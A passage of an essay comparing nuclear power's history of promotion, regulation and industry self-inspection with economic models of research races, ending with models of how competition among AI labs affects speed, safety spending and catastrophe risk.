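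It succeeded in creating a market. Reactor makers sold four units in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Most of these were far larger than any reactor then running. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

When developers have to fund each step from sales of the last, they should have time to find out how each one performs. But the two reactor makers could cover their losses from their other businesses, and their customers ordered larger reactors before anyone had run the previous size. Competition was only part of the reason. Makers of coal plants had been scaling up the same way since the early 1950s, and utilities wanted big units because they expected cheaper power from them. One executive had hoped that his huge new coal plants would run like the old ones, but reported that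 they did not.

The jump in reactor size also changed what an accident could do. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products are still decaying, and a larger core produces more. Without cooling, the core can melt. Experts had been confident that a small reactor's containment building, the thick shell around it, would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. But the makers did not enlarge the containment in proportion to the core, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through it. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at close to full scale.

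The turnkey contest also helped make the light-water reactor, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, the type that most of the world would use. The US Navy had picked it for submarines, where a reactor has to be compact, and the first full-scale American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, came out of the naval programme. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), uses the light-water reactor to illustrate technological lock-in. If every reactor built makes the next one of its type cheaper and better understood, a type with an early lead can keep it, even if another type would have done better with the same investment. Cowan writes that light water dominates although it is considered inferior to other technologies.

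That verdict is hard to check, because the alternatives never received the same investment, and Britain's later gas-cooled stations were slow and expensive to build. Still, the choice may have made power stations less safe. A compact core, which a submarine needs and a power station doesn't, produces a lot of heat in a small space and heats up quickly if the water escapes. Dozens of private buyers also ended up with what one military customer had chosen for another purpose, which is a little odd if one expects markets to explore more widely than states do. The Holifield-Gore bill would at least have led to trials of six designs.

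### The promoter as regulator

The AEC had to both promote private reactors and judge their safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a less familiar kind of reactor that makes new fuel as it runs, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to say it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to show their report to the governor of Michigan and granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Strauss had told Congress during the review that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. One commissioner who voted for the permit said that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's core melted in October 1966, though hardly any radioactivity got out.

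Walker argues that AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that anybody would build reactors. After the turnkey boom they had plenty of reactors, but they kept assuming that the safety problems would be solved. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%. Meanwhile the AEC was moving money from safety research on existing designs to developing breeder reactors.

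In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the model. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC kept the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while utilities pressed it to issue licences faster. When the results came out, the AEC had to hold public hearings, which ran for 135 days and exposed disagreement among its own experts.

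Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection the following January, and a separate agency took over development. Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon wanted a new agency in order to speed up licensing.

Some evidence suggests that closer scrutiny made plants safer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared American reactors and found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents each month, after allowing for the reactor's age and technical features. He says his data cannot show that longer reviews caused the difference, and the incidents he counted were minor.

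The government has recently moved partway back towards promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing decisions. The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner ever to be fired, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), find real gains in efficiency but warn that further changes must be carefully targeted to avoid undermining public confidence. Slow licensing has drawbacks too, since a utility that can't build a reactor may burn gas instead. But a commissioner who faces a deadline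 and can easily be fired has less reason to delay a doubtful design.

### Three Mile Island and the inspectors from other plants

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not make this clear. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies got out. Two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

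Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also turned the emergency cooling down. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging it to warn other customers. The warning never reached Three Mile Island because nobody had the job of passing it on, not because the companies were hiding the problem from competitors.

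The accident cost the plant's owner much more than it cost the public. Cleaning up took about $1 billion, while insurers paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs. So as long as the containment holds, a private owner has strong financial reasons to be careful, whatever the liability cap, but the cap matters in the rarer accident that harms people nearby.

That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010. A team of around 20, many on loan from other utilities, visited each of the 66 sites every two years. Each review took five or six weeks in all. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5, and once a year its president read out every grade in private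 to the heads of all 26 companies. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The insurer that covered damage to the plants charged less for sites with good grades.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why companies would put up with this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so the best-run company's future depended on the worst-run one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an accident would cost each of the 26 companies $1 billion in closed plants, and that one company could make it one percentage point less likely by spending $50 million. That company would save itself an expected $10 million, so it wouldn't spend the money on its own. But the other 25 would save an expected $250 million between them, so they would have good reason to make it spend.

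The companies also found it unusually easy to cooperate because most of them sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by showing one in Georgia how to run a reactor better. Companies competing to sell the same product would have more reason to keep such knowledge to themselves.

INPO's pressure was not always enough. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO complained for more than two years, but the owner did not fix the problems. Decisive action came only when the NRC, a government agency with the power to close the plant, ordered it to shut down in March 1987. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, INPO's president called it "an embarrassment to the industry and to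 the nation". A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. Some critics doubted that the NRC was tough enough for its role. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure.

Performance improved. The oil spill commission reports that emergency shutdowns became much less frequent and that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. American reactors produced under 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC had also tightened training and put resident inspectors at every site, and operators had gained more practice.

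Despite the improvement, the industry still had a near miss. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner run it for six more weeks. INPO's inspections had not caught the hole either.

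From the late 1990s, states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, with no statistically significant effect in the data before 2008. Neither result suggests that competition made the plants more dangerous. But an emergency shutdown costs the owner sales, so a profit-seeking company would try to avoid it anyway. We therefore can't learn much from studies of shutdowns about precautions against an accident that might come once in a century.

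### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The operators had switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reaction. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more weight on the reactor's design than most early accounts, which had blamed the operators. In most Western reactors the chain reaction slows if the water boils away, but at Chernobyl it sped up. When the operators pushed the control rods in to stop the reaction, the graphite sections on the rods briefly made it stronger. Soviet specialists had seen this control rod effect at another plant in 1983 and had not corrected it. A 1975 accident near Leningrad had also pointed to the design's instability, but the authorities kept it secret, and staff at similar plants did not learn what had happened. The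 Chernobyl reactor also had no containment building to hold the radioactivity in.

Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private utility. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant and disabled its emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO had prepared for a wave of less than six metres. In 2008 its staff calculated that one could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for more research and left the defences unchanged. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had housed both licensing staff and promoters. A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company and the government. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the faults that official reviews found after both this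 accident and Three Mile Island.

Japanese law put no cap on what TEPCO owed its victims, so the case is a useful test of the worry about Price-Anderson's liability cap. The law required only about $1.5 billion of cover, the damage came to many times that, and the state took control of the company in 2012. Unlimited liability had not led TEPCO to build a higher seawall. But private ownership did not make poor protection inevitable, since the Onagawa plant, owned by another private utility, was closer to the earthquake but had been built on higher ground and shut down safely.

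Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima, although none of them was at risk from a tsunami. This fits Rees's argument, except that operators now shared a reputation internationally while barely policing one another across borders. They had founded a worldwide version of INPO in 1989, after Chernobyl, and TEPCO was a member. That organization could send inspectors and give advice, but it had no international regulator to turn to if a company ignored its advice.

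Even with these accidents, nuclear power has killed few people for the electricity it produces. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, estimates 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 24.6 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.04 for wind. A terawatt-hour is about a year's electricity for 150,000 Europeans. The figures include deaths from air pollution as well as accidents. Ritchie counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl. Using the World Health Organization's projection of up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed would roughly double her nuclear estimate, which would still be far below the figure for gas.

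We can't tell from any of this whether private companies run reactors more safely than states do. By Ritchie's count, Fukushima killed about 2,300 people, five times as many as Chernobyl, but nearly all of them died from the strain of evacuation, and the Chernobyl figure excludes such deaths. Chernobyl released far more radioactivity, mainly because of how the reactor was designed and housed, and a private owner of the same reactor could have had the same explosion. A private Soviet company might have faced more questions about the design, or the same secrecy. There have been few severe accidents, and the reactors involved differed in design, regulation and ownership, so we can't separate the causes.

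France is a somewhat better comparison for the United States, because its reactors descend from a Westinghouse design. A single utility, state-owned for most of its history, has run dozens of them for over forty years without an accident like Three Mile Island. The US Navy also has an excellent record with light-water reactors. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how the private industry looked to the Navy for lessons after 1979. INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear submarine programme.

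## Who pays for development, and does competition make it too fast?

The US government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, while the reactor makers of the 1960s could draw on money from customers and from their other businesses. The source of funding affects safety because it influences whether anyone builds a technology and how soon each step follows the last.

### Paying from sales or waiting for the end

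Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology takes ten steps to develop, each costing $1 billion and lasting a year, and that the finished product is worth $15 billion. On one path, customers can use only the finished product. On the other, each of the first nine steps produces a version that earns the developer $500 million a year until the next one replaces it.

A private investor who wants a return of 10% a year values $15 billion in ten years' time at $5.8 billion today. The ten yearly payments for development are worth $6.8 billion today, so the investor turns down a project that pays only at the end. A state that borrows at 3% values the finished product at $11.2 billion and the payments at $8.8 billion, so it goes ahead. If the steps along the way can be sold, the early sales are worth another $2.6 billion today to the private investor, which is enough to make the project attractive.

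| Path | Who pays | Value today, after costs | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only at the end | Private investor wanting 10% | −$1.0 billion | Not built |
| Pays only at the end | State borrowing at 3% | +$2.4 billion | 10 |
| Saleable steps | Private investor wanting 10% | +$1.6 billion | 10 |
| Saleable steps | Sales alone, after the first $1 billion | +$1.3 billion, at 10% | 20 |

The company in the last row takes twice as long because it has to save for two years to pay for each step. If its customers stop buying, development stops. People who say that an incremental industry moves gradually probably have this case in mind. The company in the third row has the same products but finishes as quickly as the state, because investors pay for the next step before customers have paid for the last one. Saleable products make a technology easier to fund, and they slow its development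 only if outside money is scarce. AI developers sell access to each generation of models, but they have also raised large sums from investors who expect later generations to be worth much more.

A funder also has a reason to hurry when a technology earns nothing until it is finished. In the example, finishing a year late costs a private investor about 9% of the value of the finished product, compared with only about 3% for a patient state.

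The example assumes that every step works, but research often fails. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered who would pay for such uncertain work. He pointed out that insurance doesn't solve the problem, because a company insured against failure has much less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, but only imperfectly.

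Arrow also argued that knowledge, the product of research, costs very little to share, so society benefits most from a discovery if everybody can use it free of charge. But then nobody makes money by paying for the research. He concluded that private companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that the government or some other body not guided by profit would have to finance it. This is an argument for public funding, which a state could just as well divide among twenty laboratories as give to one project.

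Higher development costs can push a state towards a single developer. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and flew them against each other at Dayton, Ohio. The winner got a production contract and the others lost the money they had spent. By about 1960, a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. Companies therefore competed by submitting drawings, and the government usually paid one of them to develop its design.

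Hitch thought the new system worked badly. Companies promised too much at the design stage, and the Air Force tended to choose the most optimistic proposals. The Air Force was then stuck with one supplier, which it had to supervise closely because no competitor remained to keep the supplier efficient. If each new generation of a dangerous technology costs several times more than the last, its industry could also end up with a single supplier, even if nobody decides that a single project would be safer.

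### Monopolists and patent races

Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its product, and a new invention would make that product obsolete and earn $100 million a year. The monopolist would gain only $40 million a year from the invention, because it would lose its old profits, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. Economists now call this the replacement effect. Arrow showed that a monopolist also gains less from a small reduction in production costs, because it charges a higher price than a competitive industry would and so sells fewer units on which to save money.

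Arrow counted this against monopoly, but a developer in less of a hurry might be an advantage if the next product could cause a catastrophe. The argument applies only to a monopolist with existing income to protect. A merger of the leading AI companies would have a lot of it, but a new state project would have none, so the replacement effect gives no reason to expect a state project to be slow.

Competitors may also spend too much on finishing first. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms pursuing one prize, which goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm pays for a research programme that finishes at a random date, and spending more makes an early finish more likely. When more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first success comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

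Each firm in this race also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group. Suppose another $10 million of research raises one firm's expected winnings by $20 million. Its rivals' expected winnings fall by $15 million, and the other $5 million comes from the prize arriving sooner. After paying for the research, the firm is $10 million better off, but the firms together are $5 million worse off. Loury also found that too many firms enter the race. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competition for a patent can, but doesn't always, make research faster than is best for society.

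Firms may do more research than is good for them but less than is good for everyone else, because customers benefit when a product arrives early. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, find that the amount of research need not depend on the number of firms, and that the market does less research than society would want. But these are models of ordinary inventions. If an invention might cause a catastrophe, its early arrival can harm outsiders as well as benefit them, so whether a race is too fast depends on the size of the danger.

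### How competition can slow development

Competition can also reduce the reward for innovation. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics, explains that this depends largely on whether an inventor can stop others from using the invention. If rivals can soon develop the same thing, each firm can expect only a small part of the gain and has less reason to spend on research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued on similar grounds that large firms were a better base for research than perfect competition. Gilbert found modest evidence that large businesses gain more from better production methods. He found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does.

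A monopolist can also have more reason to innovate than a newcomer if it might lose its monopoly. Suppose it earns $100 million a year alone, but it and a challenger would earn $30 million each if the challenger entered the market with a new technology. The monopolist would pay up to $70 million a year to get the technology first, while the challenger would pay only $30 million. Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It is weaker when research is uncertain and the new technology would make the old one worthless, because the monopolist would then be replacing its own profits, as in Arrow's argument. But the prospect of losing a lot by coming second gives a national project with a foreign rival another reason to hurry.

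The effect of competition also depends on how far apart the competitors are. In some of the models Gilbert surveys, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, because the leader could always speed up to stay in front. He compares this to a sailing race in which the boat in front only has to block the others' wind. Once its rivals give up, the leader can carry on as if it were alone, so adding a weak competitor may have no effect on it. This depends on research being fairly predictable. If a lucky discovery could put a follower in front, the follower may spend more than the leader to catch up.

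Firms may also hold back to let another firm find out whether a technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. But its release shows everyone whether its system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival learns something about its own. When private testing is good, the firms learn little from a release, and the advantage of being first can lead both to release too early. When private testing is poor, each firm may prefer to wait and let the other take the risk, even though they would earn more in total if both released at once.

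In this model, the two firms are likely to release too early if the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low. If the chance is higher, they release less than would maximize their joint profits, and if it is higher still, neither would release a system whether or not they were competing. The rush to release when the danger looks modest is worrying because firms may underestimate the danger or disagree about how large it is. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after trying it. If a failure could not be undone, letting a rival go first would be a poor way to learn about it.

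### Racing although success would be bad

Two papers from 2026 add the risk of a catastrophe to the patent-race model and examine how the number of AI developers affects that risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

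They find that fragmentation, the division of a given development effort among more developers, moves resources from safety to speed. A sole developer with all the researchers and computers gains from speed only because AGI arrives earlier. If several firms divide the same researchers and computers among themselves, each also gains by getting ahead of the others. A catastrophe would hurt them all, so part of the benefit of one firm's safety work goes to its rivals. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even though the industry has no more resources than the sole developer had.

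Above a critical number of firms, the firms in the model keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 60. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, so each firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets its rival win still faces the catastrophe, and its expected value is −40. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, a firm is therefore better off winning the race than losing it.

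Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could help explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to develop it, and why a company might sincerely ask for regulation of its whole industry. But a company that thought the danger was small would race too, so we can't infer from a company's racing that it expects a loss.

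More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With fewer firms than the critical number, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. Above the critical number, the effect on safety reverses. A limit on computing power might therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. But the critical number comes from a model and depends on the size of the prize and the danger, neither of which anyone has measured, so we can't use it to say whether three AI companies, or ten, would be too many.

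*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that each firm can make now or postpone. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush into a project they expect to lose money on. A larger shared catastrophe doesn't necessarily stop them, because in the model staying out gives no protection from it. The paper finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe releases. It argues that this could work even if nobody would be left to sue after the worst outcome, because the same failures could also cause smaller disasters, and a firm that fears paying for those has a reason to avoid the failures.

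### What a month's delay is worth

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a race of this kind in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper follows AI companies, or "labs", through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

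Suppose *N* labs are moving at the same speed, and one considers arriving a month later. If every lab took an extra month, the industry's total hazard over the takeoff period would fall by some amount *V*. Each lab contributes one *N*th of the hazard, so one lab's delay lowers it by only *V*/*N*.

The delay has two costs for the lab. The first is that it receives everything a month later, which costs it a fraction *r*, the monthly discount rate. The second is a smaller chance of the prize. Each lab starts with a chance of 1/*N*, and in Gan's model a month's delay reduces this by

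κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*)

where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start. Multiplying this by the prize Π gives the expected loss. The lab stands to gain Π/*N* + *B* in all, and as a fraction of that the loss is

κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain together. So the lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

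*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle, the reduction in hazard it requires before it will accept another month of waiting. The first term is *Nr* rather than *r* because the lab bears the whole loss from waiting but counts only 1/*N* of the safety benefit. The second term comes from the contest for the prize.

Suppose a common rule, which limits every developer at once, delays all the labs by a month. Hazard falls by the full *V*. No lab's chance of winning the prize changes, so the delay only discounts the prize, and the hurdle is just *r*. Setting *N* to 1 gives the same result, so a sole lab in this model would choose the same pace as a group of labs under the best common rule.

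In Gan's baseline with three labs, *r* is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The first term is then 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. At this κ, a lab a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other would win the prize 55% of the time, so the race isn't winner-take-all.

In the baseline, a month's delay prevents more hazard when the labs are moving faster, so they speed up until *V* reaches their hurdle. A higher hurdle therefore makes them go faster. This depends on safety research making real progress during the delay. If it made none, even labs under a common rule would go as fast as they could.

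The figures below show what follows from assumed inputs. They are not forecasts or measurements of real companies.

| Arrangement | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
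| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Risk increases most between a common rule and two racing labs. Going from two labs to four adds less, but still a lot. But the common rule in the first row is an extreme policy. Under it, the labs would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on better models, and would finish within six years only because computing power doubles every six months in the model. If a common rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, not far below the figure for two labs.

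Gan also gives each lab its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources. Gan's table is therefore closer to showing the effect of new competitors entering than of breaking up an existing company. For the figures above, Gan assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's hazard if all the labs keep to the same research share. If each extra lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

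The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make the model produce that result. The model can therefore be used to calculate how strong the contest would have to be if labs spent half, but not as evidence that the contest makes them do so. With these inputs, impatience and the uncounted hazard account for only 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, and the contest must account for the rest.

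The effects are smaller if the starting danger is lower. Gan also fitted the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which lowers the hurdle for three racing labs to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the baseline. The contest also accounts for less of this difference, 44%, down from 65%. The share depends on whether one removes the contest or the uncounted hazard first, so these figures are averaged over both orders.

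If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle on spending half their computing power. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe. Gan argues that the risk of catastrophe from a fast takeoff should be higher than these estimates, because they also cover futures without one. That seems right, but the size of the effect still depends on the full-speed risk, which experts disagree about widely.

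Gan also leaves two groups out of the labs' calculations. The first is everyone outside the industry, so even the common rule in the table is best only for the labs. They might go slower if they counted the harm to outsiders, or faster if they counted the benefits to customers. The second is the customers who pay for AI during the takeoff period. The labs in the model get no income from them and race for a reward at the end, like the developer in the earlier example with nothing to sell along the way. Income from existing products might lead real labs to use more of their computers for customers and fewer for research, but it could also pay for more computers.

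### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the race would also stop if every lab immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable. The labs would all be working from the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead and the contest term κ(*N* − 1)π would disappear. They would slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Publishing also changes the other part of the hurdle. When labs keep their findings private, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only an *N*th of the added hazard. When they publish everything, each lab contributes an *N*th of the common progress. A lab that speeds up then brings its own arrival forward by only an *N*th as much, and it still counts an *N*th of the hazard. The two fractions cancel, which leaves a hurdle of *r*, the same as under a common rule. If only the contest were removed and the labs kept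 separate research programmes, the hurdle would be *Nr*. In the baseline they would then spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, compared with 0.06% if they published everything.

In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that waits six months before releasing a discovery has a six-month head start, which brings back some of the contest. Labs could also keep their best work private, and it would be hard to prove that they had. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could read the findings too. Publishing only safety research, or letting inspectors check how much a lab spends on safety, wouldn't have the same effect, since a lab could still get ahead by keeping its other discoveries secret.

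The model also leaves open Arrow's question of who would pay for development. It assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the labs do, and that one lab still wins the prize even though none can get ahead. Real investors might not buy more computers for a company that had to give every discovery to its competitors immediately. That would slow development further, and could leave the state as its main funder.

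## Do more competitors take more risks?

In the investment models just described, developers mainly decide how fast to go. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older, simpler model in which they decide how careful to be and time plays no part. It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the mathematics would fit any technology where finishing first matters a lot.

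Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost could have a high *e* without any ill feeling towards its rivals.

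The last quantity, µ, is the weight of capability in a team's score. Dropping every precaution raises the score by 1. If µ is 1, that makes up for the largest possible difference in capability, so dropping precautions can easily decide the race. If µ is 5, it makes up for only a fifth of the largest difference.

### Why an extra rival makes teams less careful

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams are then in the same situation, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

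Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, and that is worth *es* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The gain is therefore ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

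*es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*. When µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

A team with more rivals gives up less by making a small cut in safety. If it has many rivals, it will probably lose, in which case its own precautions won't matter. The cut improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, as long as it has at least one.

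With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With *e* = 0.5, it is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Only the product *en* matters here, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would have no chance of a disaster. This is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams.

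### When more teams reduce the risk

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team then expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team has to take risks to have much of a chance. In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins. A team takes every precaution if its capability is at least *en* − *e* + 1, and otherwise chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by that threshold.

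When µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the threshold with two teams is 1.5, so each team has a 30% chance of being weak enough to cut corners. With five teams the threshold is 3, and the chance is 60%. More competition makes each team less careful, but the winner cuts corners only if every team is below the threshold, which happens 9% of the time with two teams (0.3²) and 7.8% of the time with five (0.6⁵). The best of five weak teams is also likely to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, so when the winner has cut corners, the chance of a disaster averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The overall risk therefore falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

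Adding teams reduces the risk in this case because at least one of them is likely to be strong enough to win carefully. But by the same formula, the risk is lowest with four teams, at 1.25%, and rises to 4.8% with eight and 17% with ten, because each new rival raises the threshold until even strong teams feel pressure to take risks. If capability matters less, adding teams may not reduce the risk at all. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

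This does not mean that a government should break up a careful project. In this model each new team brings its own talent, so the best of five teams is usually better than the best of two. Dividing one team's staff among five would not have that effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the division of a fixed pool of resources and find that it makes AGI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues add that the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about one another's capabilities.

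### The perfectly safe monopolist

In this model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, and the chance of a disaster is zero. The formula 1 − µ/(*en*) doesn't apply, because a lone team can't improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

The zero risk for a lone team depends on two assumptions. The first is that a team without competitors has no reason to hurry, which was not true of the nuclear monopolies. The second is that full precautions always work, but the 1954 hydrogen bomb test went wrong because its designers misjudged how an isotope would behave. Removing a competitor would not by itself have corrected that mistake.

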